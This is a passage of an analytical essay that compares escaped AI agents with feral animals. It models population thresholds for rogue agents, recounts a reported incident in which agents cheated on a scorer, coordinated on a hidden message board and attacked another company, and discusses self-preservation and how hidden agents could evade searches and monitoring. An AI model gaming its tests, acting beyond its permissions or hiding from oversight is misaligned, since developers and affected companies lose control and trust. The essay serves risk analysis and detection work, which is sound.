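Growth now requires p(N) to exceed μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. To work out how p(N) rises with N, they treat breaking in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the cost of looking deeper rises exponentially. They assume that each step deeper solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, and that N units which share their discoveries do N times as much useful work as one. Putting these together gives:

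p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that testers measured in a group of size N_ref, and β measures how much the group gains from growing. Each time the group doubles, its chance of failure falls to 2^(−β) of what it was. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the group size at which additions just balance losses:

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In their main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, the group needs 20% to grow, and β is 0.035. At that β, each doubling of the group lowers the chance of failure by only about 2.4% of its current value, so 32 agents succeed 12% of the time. The group has to double almost five times, to about 463 agents, before it reaches 20%. A group of 400 would therefore shrink, while a group of 500 of the same agents would grow. Agents do not need to find mates, but because they succeed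 more often in larger groups, there is still a minimum size below which the group shrinks.

If a few agents fail in a test, that would therefore not show that a few hundred are safe. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to gradually increase the number of agents in controlled settings, measure how their success rises, and repeat the exercise for each new model.

### How far to trust the threshold

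The weakest part of the model is β, which nobody has measured on the task of adding agents to a population. The closest public data come from OpenAI, which reported how 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to the results at five settings and got values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, these values put the threshold anywhere from about 1,780 units down to 88. On a test of difficult web searches, β was higher, between 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit uses three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data do not contradict the model.

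Biologists distinguish the effect of group size on one part of life from its effect on the growth of the whole population, and the same distinction applies to agents. These data suggest that larger groups of agents are better at one task, as larger packs of wolves might be better at hunting. They don't show that larger groups grow faster, because growth also depends on losses and on the machines available.

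The gains from adding agents may also stop at some point. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that on harder problems the gains from parallel agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, Tanaka's own laboratory has found that adding agents helps only up to a point, after which groups split into camps. In its test, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. The Croatian report *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* says that sixteen agents did best.

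The flag result probably applies less to break-ins than it seems to, because a group guessing a flag fails if its members disagree, while a group trying to break into a computer needs only one member to find a way in. The agents can also split into smaller teams when they get in each other's way. Crawley and Tanaka worked out what happens if gains slow, stop or reverse, and their formula also gives the effect of changing the other numbers.

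| Change to the example | Group size needed for growth |
|---|---|
| None | About 463 |
| Useful work rises more slowly than the group (as N^0.72) | About 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off in groups well above 1,500 | About 550, but no group grows if β is below about 0.026 |
| Crowding reduces useful work above 1,500 units | Between 761 and 2,610; larger groups shrink |
| The 16 test agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | About 90 |
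| Losses are a quarter higher | About 2,900 |
| Losses are twice as high | About 1.7 million |

The last three rows are calculated here from the formula. The figure of 463 looks fragile, since modest changes move it by a factor of five or more. The threshold is much more sensitive to losses than to most other things, at least while β is small. If defenders shut agents down at twice the rate, no group that a developer now runs could grow. Better models lower the threshold, and once the 16 test agents succeed 20% of the time, they are already at it.

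The model also leaves out luck. Its equation tracks the average, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole group. Suppose that each success adds one unit per member and a fifth of the units disappear in each period. At the threshold, one attempt in five succeeds. In a typical run of five periods, the group shrinks by a fifth four times and grows by 80% once, which takes 463 units down to about 341. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups grow a great deal. A group that acts jointly would need well over 463 units before it was likely to grow, which is a reason to think a group just above the threshold is less dangerous than it looks.

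The assumption that additions rise in proportion to the group's size is also generous. It holds when one discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, gives access to enough machines for every member to start a copy, but not when a thousand agents spend a day breaking into a single server. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that machines never run short, although Air and colleagues suspect that the supply of suitable machines is the main bottleneck.

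### If larger groups are easier to find

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the same share of units disappears whatever the size of the group. They point out that larger groups may be easier to detect, which would make μ rise with N, but they don't work out the consequences.

In the paper's example, a small rise in the loss rate would be enough to prevent growth. When the group doubles from 463 to 926 units, its success rate rises from 20% to just under 22%. If each success adds one unit per member, the group grows only while its loss rate is below its success rate. A group that lost 20% of its units per period at 463 units and 22% at 926 would not grow at either size. Because β is small, cooperation raises the success rate slowly, so detection would only have to improve a little faster to cancel the gain.

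Cooperating agents also have to communicate. A shared message board lets them pool discoveries, but an investigator who finds the board has found all of them, as a hunter who follows one wolf may find the pack. By this argument, μ should rise with group size, perhaps steeply.

Numbers can also protect a group, as they protect animals whose predators can eat only so many at once. A security team that can clear twenty machines a day removes 20% of a group of a hundred, but only 2% of a group of a thousand. μ then falls as the group grows, which creates a stronger version of the threshold that Crawley and Tanaka describe. This could happen even if agents gained nothing from working together, since it depends only on the defenders' capacity. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether defenders can remove agents all at once, by closing an account or fixing a flaw, or have to clean machines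 one by one.

### Agents may escape in larger numbers

Animals tend to escape a few at a time, as when a fence breaks and six pigs get out, or somebody empties an aquarium into a pond. Cassey and colleagues concluded that keeping the number of animals released below ten makes a lasting population unlikely, though only keeping a species out completely can guarantee that none forms.

Developers already run far larger groups of agents than that. OpenAI had about 10,000 working at once on the Navier–Stokes math problem, though public data on groups in cyber tests only cover up to 16 agents. About 1,200 agents took part in the July incident. If one fault freed all the agents in such a group, the escaped group could exceed a threshold of several hundred on the first day and skip the stage when small groups usually fail.

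Agents acting outside their permissions are not yet founders of a new population, and the July agents left no copies behind. The size of the founding group is the number of agents running on compute that the developer can't switch off. Each agent may have to reach such compute separately, or one agent's success may open the way for the rest. Even a thousand agents that get there may die out, like game birds released in an unsuitable country, if the machines they reach can't run them for long.

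Several small escapes may matter more than one large one. *Parsing propagule pressure* reports that in an unfamiliar environment, the number of separate introductions contributed more to colonisation than the size of each. If agents have a strong Allee effect, groups of five or ten that escape separately should die out, provided they don't find one another. If agents have no Allee effect, each escape is another chance to establish, at the odds in the first table, and a company takes the same risk by losing one agent ten times as by losing ten at once.

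## What changes when the escapee can plan?

Trappers catch feral pigs by putting corn where the pigs already feed. They don't have to know anything about an individual pig, because hunger brings it back every day. People expect escapees to have few wants and predictable habits because of animals like these. A running agent needs even less than a pig does, only compute. But how it gets compute, or anything else, depends on what it has worked out about its situation, and it can revise those conclusions within the hour.

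### How long a change of habits takes

Natural selection shaped an animal's everyday goals to serve reproduction, according to *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI. Pigs learn, but their hunger, wariness and urge to mate change mainly through selection.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection with faster ways of adapting. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions in each generation, and only those that took the successful one have offspring. An individual inherits f, its probability of taking the first action, and p is the probability that the first action succeeds. A family line grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A line that always takes the same action dies out the first time the other one succeeds. With any other f, the line loses this much growth per generation, measured in the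 logarithm of its size:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Suppose a herd of pigs feeds by night half the time, because night and day have always been equally safe. Then hunters arrive, and feeding by night becomes the successful choice in nine generations out of ten. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.5, R is 0.37. If one pig in a thousand already feeds by night nine times out of ten, its descendants will need about 19 generations on average to make up half the herd. If only one in a million does, they will need about 38. Real herds would usually take longer, because an animal that chooses wrongly rarely loses all its offspring.

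Lo and Zhao then let individuals learn and pass on what they learn, so adaptation no longer depends on a few lucky ancestors. In the fastest version of the model, an agent decides how many variants of itself to make, tests them and keeps the best. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly as 2 log n, where n is the number of variants, so going from ten variants to a hundred helps about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. On harder problems, the gain levels off.

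Agents can already pass on what they learn, as they did with their notes in Anthropic's test, and they can also search for solutions together. According to OpenAI, as cited by Lo and Zhao, the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem tried different approaches, shared partial results and reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours, a much shorter time than the fifteen years or more that nineteen generations of pigs take.

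Fast adaptation is useful only if the agents are aiming at the right thing. Lo and Zhao show that when an agent judges its variants by the wrong standard, trying more variants leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores by that standard keep improving. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July.

### What the agents did in July

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through records of the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Words like "believed" are shorthand here for what the July agents wrote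 in their reasoning and then acted on.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. These agents started looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so noticed one another. On the evening of 8 July one of them set up the message board, and within a few hours more than fifty agents were using it. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, reports that they had a general-purpose cheat within four hours.

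The agents held back from using the cheat. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that the automatic scorer would check how they found each answer and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the cheat would have worked on the first evening. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on projects to make cheating look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Finding those clues seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers, since many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

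An observer who knew everything about the agents' hardware and upkeep would not have predicted the attack, because it followed from a mistaken belief about how somebody would mark a test. The episode fits Lo and Zhao's result about wrong standards, since adding hundreds of agents moved the group further and faster in a direction that was no use to it.

The agents also divided the work. About ten hours after the board began, its founder came across an agent with the same task and a larger budget, and handed over its research. The newcomer became an organiser, and while it was active it sent out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received a job that traced back to it. The agents adopted code words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work. They still had conflicts, and they found no general way past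 the scorer in the period the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the organising helped the agents and how much distracted them.

A change of plan could spread through the group in hours. Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and once another had confirmed it, hundreds dropped their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online discussion of the findings, quotes its reasoning.

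### Would an escaped agent try to stay running?

The agents' behaviour in July shows that they can plan, but it doesn't settle whether they would want to survive. The best-known reason to expect that they would is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote Stephen Omohundro's 2008 claim that AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

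An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off without fearing death. Suppose a task has probability p_on of getting done if the agent keeps running, and p_off if somebody stops it. To an agent that cares only about the task, staying on is worth p_on − p_off. For a robot sent to fetch coffee when nobody else can go, the difference might be 0.95 − 0. The robot then has a reason to avoid being switched off, as long as doing so helps the task more than it hinders it. If a second robot can take over, the difference shrinks to almost nothing, and once the coffee is on the table it is zero.

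An agent therefore has this reason to persist only while its task is unfinished and nobody else will finish it. This still covers many cases, because some tasks, such as keeping a website online or making as much money as possible, never end. Even then, an agent may not realize that persisting would help it do the task, or its training may have made it accept being stopped even at the task's expense.

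In July the agents behaved more as this arithmetic predicts than as animals with a survival instinct would. Many had got the answer by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next, so their own runs were worth little to them. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' tasks. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs this way, and the rest of the group learned from the result.

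Some animals also sacrifice themselves, mostly for relatives, as bees do when they defend a hive. The July agents were in a sense more closely related than bees, because most were copies of one model. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest mainly to an internal model. But bees defend the hive because hives with such defenders left more descendants, and that explanation doesn't apply to the July agents, which had no descendants. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents joined in because they thought the group's research into cheating would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

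Looking for animal-like wants in AI may be a mistake. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" for two unrelated things: the drives that an evolved creature has in every situation and that serve its survival, and the narrow, context-dependent targets that a program pursues without any sense of self. Boudry adds that a program nobody asks to do anything will sit idle forever, and cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand, do a brief task and disappear, leaving no lasting individual to have a survival instinct.

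This is true of a chatbot, which waits for a question, but less true of an agent, whose program keeps prompting the model for the next step. The July agents worked for days without anyone asking them anything. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay made a similar point and added that agents can manage increasingly long tasks.

The July incident can't show whether agents stop when they have finished, because the ones with impossible tasks never finished. On 12 July a large share of the runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator of the attack the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

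### Could selection produce a drive to survive?

A drive to survive could also come from selection, which requires no reasoning. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of the animals it infects, even though it has no brain.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants inherit them. He expects competition to push companies and governments into giving agents increasing freedom. An agent that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better, and people will copy the designs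 that do well. A new generation of AI could appear within minutes of the last, so this could happen much faster than evolution in animals. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents would come to pursue their own continuation with little regard for people, even if nobody designed them to.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet. Dog breeding meets them, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people decide which dogs have puppies. Blind selection, where nobody is choosing on purpose, tends to produce selfish creatures. They think Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

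To separate the two, they borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The last column of the table applies some of these dimensions to escaped agents.

| | Feral pigs | Dog breeds | AI models today | Escaped agents that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators | Whichever copies keep running and copying, unless the agents choose |
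| Where differences come from | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Largely deliberate design | Nowhere if copies are exact; otherwise notes and altered instructions |
| Size of each change | Mostly small | Mostly small | Often large | Either |
| Who passes traits on | Parents | Parents | Any developer whose ideas others borrow | Any agent that shares its notes |

A population of exact copies can grow without evolving. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because the viruses reproduce without variation. Agents that write notes for their successors are closer to Darwinian evolution, since the notes differ and some help more than others. But Boudry and Friederich also point out that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, and they see no reason why this would be any blinder than human breeding. Selection by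 a planner favours whatever traits the planner wants, selfish or not.

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can produce results that nobody intended. But they note that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its makers understand its workings less well. Domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe either, since some people have bred dogs to fight.

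In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from open environments and control erodes. They say that replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

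This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI breeders will find it harder to stay in charge. People bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, which didn't make the animals better at escaping, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape their control. The paper adds that once a model's weights are public, nobody centrally controls how it is copied and modified, and many users with different aims shape what spreads.

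Boudry answered in his essay on the brooms, a version of which Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He argues that users with different aims are like the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops, each acting as a breeder, and that even users with bad intentions choose on purpose. One of the April paper's examples of a step towards open evolution is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that people still set the coding tests that decide which versions survive. He also observes that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control.

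The chess comparison seems weak. A chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent that gets better at finding software flaws also gets better at escaping a sandbox. The July incident supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on this point. OpenAI calls the main model involved "highly persistent". Persistence is useful in an agent with a hard task, but in July it probably helped keep agents working on impossible tasks long after they should have given up.

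The incident is not evidence of blind selection, because the agents had no offspring. But selection might have played a part earlier, during training. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which farmers change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best. OpenAI's agents had already used message boards in training before July, and if the runs that did so scored better, training could have strengthened the habit without anyone intending it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

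### Where the two sides agree

In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's argument as a commentary, together with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose paper he had criticised. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) quotes his judgement that their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" is overstated. They answer that developers can test complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. To show that the danger is near, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. In one of these, by Palisade, people had told the agents to copy themselves, so it shows ability but not inclination.

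The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests:

- Controlled breeding and blind evolution are different processes, even though both meet Lewontin's conditions.
- Blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, and half-successful attempts to stamp it out would favour the agents that are hardest to remove.
- It has not happened yet. Müller and colleagues write that the copying seen so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution".
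- Nobody should release self-replicating agents into the wild. Boudry supports a ban, and he thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release them anyway, by accident or on purpose.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close the danger is, how bad it would be and how to act while the answers are uncertain. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because that range includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that this approach ignores what people lose by giving up a technology, and he blames such rules for opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The dispute matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because most AI users would lose nothing. It matters more for the centralised and complete control over AI reproduction that the April paper's authors also recommend,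 which would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models.

The dispute about how close the danger is will be hard to settle without something to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the contrast between breeder and ecosystem useful, but want regulators to have a reproducible test of when an AI system can evolve enough to need special controls. The test would cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Two copies of the same model could then get different results if one kept notes for its successors and the other started afresh each time.

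### Is "rogue" the right word?

The investigation supports much of the objection by Misra and others that the agents were doing what their developers had trained them to do. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. Boudry goes further and rejects the word "deception" for current language models. In biology, he says, deception benefits the deceiver's own survival or its descendants, whereas a model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anybody.

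But Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, and took part anyway. A dog that chases a ball into the neighbour's garden doesn't know it is trespassing. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack another company, and their developers had meant to keep them apart. They were rogue in the sense that nobody effectively controlled them.

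The word "rogue" is more misleading about motive. A rogue elephant is dangerous because it has left the herd, but most of the July agents joined the attack only after finding a group, and they did so to help it. People who expect a hostile loner may pay too little attention to many cooperative agents each doing a small job. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

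### What a warden could and could not predict

Wardens can predict a herd's movements from the weather and the state of the crops. Anyone trying to predict the July agents would have needed to know what the agents had read, what they had wrongly inferred from it and what other agents had told them, and to allow for nearly all of them changing plans on the same day. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so when one makes a mistake, many are likely to make the same mistake, whereas individual pigs respond differently to a new danger or food supply.

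The similarity between copies does have one advantage. Nobody can repeat the escape of a particular herd, but a developer can put the same model into the same situation a thousand times in a sealed laboratory and count the outcomes. These tests work only if the developer thinks of the right situation, and outsiders without access to the model can't run them. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model from the July incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

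Escaped pigs keep foraging because their hunger returns, but some escaped agents may stop on their own. An agent that has finished its task has no reason to keep running unless its instructions include one. In the growth rule, agents that stop add to d without any effort from defenders, and a population made up entirely of such agents would disappear when their tasks ended.

Even if most escaped agents soon stopped, a few exceptions could rebuild their numbers. Suppose 1,000 agents escape and 990 stop within a day. The other ten have open-ended tasks, and they copy themselves along with their instructions. If they double every day and a half, like the worm in Guan and colleagues' test network, there will be 1,000 again ten days later, all with tasks that give them no reason to stop. Nobody knows what share of real agents would keep going, and it probably depends more on the instructions people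 give them than on the model. The agents on iLands, which must earn money to keep running, already have a task that ends only when they run out of funds.

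## Can hidden agents be found as escaped animals are?

Searchers expect to find an escaped animal near its food or shelter, because it has to return to both. Searching there works fairly well for pigs but badly for the Burmese python, a snake from Southeast Asia that has lived wild in southern Florida for more than twenty years and can grow to over five metres.

### How hard it is to see a python

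In *Estimating Detection Probability for Burmese Pythons with Few Detections and Zero Recaptures*, Nafus, Mazzotti and Reed (2020) tested ordinary searching under favourable conditions. They chose a canal with good visibility where people had often caught pythons. Small teams walked its banks on 59 days, covering 486 km, and found six pythons. The researchers put radio transmitters in three and released them where they were caught. On 38 of the survey days, the signals placed at least one tagged python within 10 metres of the canal, but the searchers never saw one. The tagged snakes were fully in the open only 14% of the times they were tracked by radio.

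Nafus and colleagues put the probability of detecting a python between 0.0001 and 0.0146, depending on the statistical method and how they measured search effort. Even the highest figure is about one in seventy, and it comes from an easy place to search. Most of the Everglades is remote, and much of it floods for part of the year. Researchers still have no robust estimate of how many pythons live there, according to USGS's *Invasive Burmese python research in the Greater Everglades*.

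Trackers can also use one animal to find others. They catch it, fit it with a transmitter and release it, and it leads them to its companions, so they call it a Judas animal. Goats suit the method because they seek company. On the Galápagos island of Isabela, conservationists released more than 700 Judas goats after hunting from helicopters had made feral goats scarce. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the conservationists shot 3,439 feral goats found with the tagged ones.

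Pythons mostly live alone, but they gather to breed between December and April. Smith, Cherkiss and colleagues (*Betrayal*, 2016) tracked 25 tagged pythons, some for more than one breeding season. Over 33 seasons of tracking in total, the tagged snakes led the team to other pythons eight times, and the team caught 14 new ones.

Some animals avoid traps, and pest controllers call them trap-shy. In *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control*, Vattiato, Garvey and colleagues (2024) studied a New Zealand forest reserve with enough traps that every possum should have had at least one in its home range. They estimated that a small group of the possums was probably easy to trap and a larger group was trap-shy. Traps that kill remove the easily trapped animals first, so a falling catch can make the population look smaller than it is.

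Suppose that 30 out of 100 possums each have a 30% chance of entering a trap on any night, and the other 70 each have a 1% chance. After a month, the catch has fallen by 95%, from about ten on the first night to one every two nights, but about half of the possums are still there.

### Camouflage, wariness and chosen concealment

The python's colouring and its habit of lying still are products of evolution. Both stay the same whether or not anyone is looking, so searchers can measure how well the camouflage works and plan for it.

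Wariness comes from being hunted, but it isn't always clear whether the survivors have learned to be wary or the hunters have removed the bold animals. *Population Estimation and Trappability of the European Badger (Meles meles)* gives both explanations for badgers that are hard to trap after a cull. Hunters can sometimes get round this wariness by changing the bait. In simulations by Vattiato and colleagues, using several lures at once removed possums faster than using one lure or switching between them. The simulations assumed that a possum's distrust of one lure doesn't extend to the others.

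An agent can also choose how to hide based on how it thinks the searcher works, whereas a badger can be wary of a trap but can't read the trapper's plans. The July agents held back their cheat for fear of the automatic scorer, even though nobody had caught them before.

Only this kind of hiding has no parallel in escaped animals. Human fugitives have always hidden this way, so detectives may be better guides here than wardens. Unlike camouflage, it can fail because the agent is wrong about the searcher, as the July agents seem to have been. An agent can also be bluffed, as a python can't, and may hold back because it wrongly believes someone is searching for it.

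### When can searchers declare an area clear?

One python is enough to prove that there are pythons in an area. No number of empty searches can prove that there are none. Searchers can only work out how likely they would be to find nothing if an animal were there. If each search finds it with probability p, and the searches are independent of one another, the chance that n searches all miss it is:

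(1 − p)^n

With p at 0.01 and n at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To find how many empty searches it takes to reach that level, solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Nafus and colleagues used this formula for the canal. At their highest detection rate, searchers would need 204 visits without finding a python to be 95% confident that there were none, and at their lowest rate they would need 25,453.

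The 5% is the chance that 300 searches would all miss a python that is there. The chance that one is there after 300 empty searches also depends on how likely it was before anyone searched. If it was 50%, it falls to just under 5%. If it was 90%, it falls only to 31%.

*Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* (Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for brown treesnakes on Rota, a Pacific island. In September 2014, a trap near the island's seaport caught a young brown treesnake. The species had already wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam, another island in the region. A response team searched 639 km of forest transects at night within a 47-hectare area and found no more snakes.

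To interpret this, Yackel Adams and colleagues needed a detection rate. On Guam, a standard night's search had a 7% chance of finding any particular snake. They halved this rate for Rota because it had more prey, and well-fed snakes move about less. For each possible density of snakes, they then calculated λ, the number the team should have expected to find. The chance of finding none is e^(−λ). At 0.16 snakes per hectare, λ is about 3, and e^(−3) is about 5%. The team could therefore be 95% confident that the density was lower than that, which means no more than seven or eight snakes in the 47 hectares.

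A few snakes could still have been there, which matters because the population on Guam grew from at most ten founders, possibly from a single pregnant female.

### Why the sum fails when the target responds

The calculation for Rota assumes that the team searched the right place, that it knew roughly how visible the snakes were, and that each search was an independent chance to find one. A snake can't do much to make these assumptions false, because it doesn't know that there is a search.

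Suppose a target is as easy to find at first but learns a little from each search, so that p falls by 1% of its current value every time. After 300 empty searches, the chance of having missed it is 39%, compared with 5% for a target that doesn't learn. That chance never falls below about 37%, because p shrinks so quickly that even endless searches have a limited total chance of finding the target.

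An agent that understands the search doesn't need to learn gradually how to avoid it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it knows what the searchers look at and can avoid all of it, in which case every search will miss it. Otherwise, the usual calculation gives a 0.049 chance that 300 searches all miss it. The overall chance of missing it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.049, or about 24%, and more searches of the same kind can't bring this below 20%. A different kind of search that the agent doesn't know about could then help more than another thousand repetitions.

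The detection rate may also be wrong. If testers measure it on agents that aren't trying to hide, it may be a poor estimate for agents that are.

### What gives an agent away

A python can lie still for long periods, but a running copy of an agent uses processors the whole time, and somebody pays for them. To copy itself to another machine, an agent may have to move tens of gigabytes. If it rents compute, it needs an account and a way to pay. It may visit websites far more often than a person would. Companies record many of these things automatically and can search last month's logs, while people hunting a python can only search the swamp as it is now.

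Pythons leave similar traces by shedding DNA into the water. According to *Environmental DNA (eDNA) Sampling Improves Occurrence and Detection Estimates*, laboratory tests had a 91% to 100% chance of picking up python DNA in a water sample that contained it. This suggests that looking for traces can work much better than looking for the animal itself, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the chance of seeing a snake, and a positive sample doesn't lead anyone to the animal. Looking for traces can probably work much better for agents too.

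No one person can see all the traces a hidden agent leaves. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses, but usually not what it is for. A website's owner sees visits, and a payment company sees payments. Each would have to notice something suspicious in the part it sees.

The large number of lawful agents makes hidden ones harder to find. A searcher who finds a brown treesnake on Rota knows it is an intruder. But an agent that opens accounts, rents processors and moves model files may be doing exactly what its owner wants, as the agents on Tencent's cloud were.

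Suppose a provider hosts a million agents, 100 of them rogue, and has a test that catches 90% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags one in a thousand lawful ones. It would flag 90 rogue agents and about 1,000 lawful ones, so about 8% of the alarms would be real. Staff would have to investigate every alarm, and if they got used to false ones, they might stop looking closely. With ten million lawful agents and the same 100 rogue ones, less than 1% of the alarms would be real.

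A large population of rogue agents will probably show up somewhere, in a bill or a log, even if each agent is hard to find. If each of 300 agents has an independent 1% chance of being found in one search, the chance of finding at least one is 95%, the same as for 300 such searches for a single agent. A few agents on hijacked machines whose owners don't check their bills could go unnoticed for much longer. Finding one agent is enough to alert the searchers, but eradication requires finding them all.

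### Hiding inside an AI company

In May 2026, METR published a study of what AI models could get away with inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without the company's knowledge, but thought they were unlikely to keep these hidden from an investigation. An agent would have to make transcripts, cloud records and bills consistent with one another, and the models made obvious mistakes.

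David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses that a hostile model could exploit. He found plenty, but estimated that a model doing anything substantial would be caught within days, or weeks at most. When METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell good plans for evading the company's monitoring from bad ones, they did little better than chance.

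METR's judgement is reassuring only if somebody investigates, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing that summer. The judgement also depends on models being poor at planning over long periods, which AI companies are working hard to change. METR planned to repeat the exercise later in the year. The judgement applies least well to agents outside a company, where no single investigator can demand all the records. METR had judged in 2024 that hidden clusters of agents would be impractical to shut down.

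AI companies can measure their detection rate by planting examples of misbehaviour among a model's ordinary work and counting how many their monitoring catches. Yackel Adams and colleagues suggest something similar for snakes, where searchers would look for stand-ins placed at random spots. But planted examples of misbehaviour only cover the kinds that the testers thought of.

### The wiki that nobody was watching

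According to Mint, outside researchers reported in early September that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, attributed the edits to OpenAI's agents and said the agents had been using the site as a message board since May to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI replied that it couldn't respond properly to a report it hadn't been allowed to see. It also disputed an outside expert's view that some of the activity amounted to attempted hacking.

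The agents were hardly hidden, since anyone could read the pages and about half of the agents had signed with names that suggested a link to OpenAI. They stayed out of the news for months mainly because few people had reason to look at an obscure wiki. But when the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents took steps to keep their messages available, and some messages discussed how to avoid detection.

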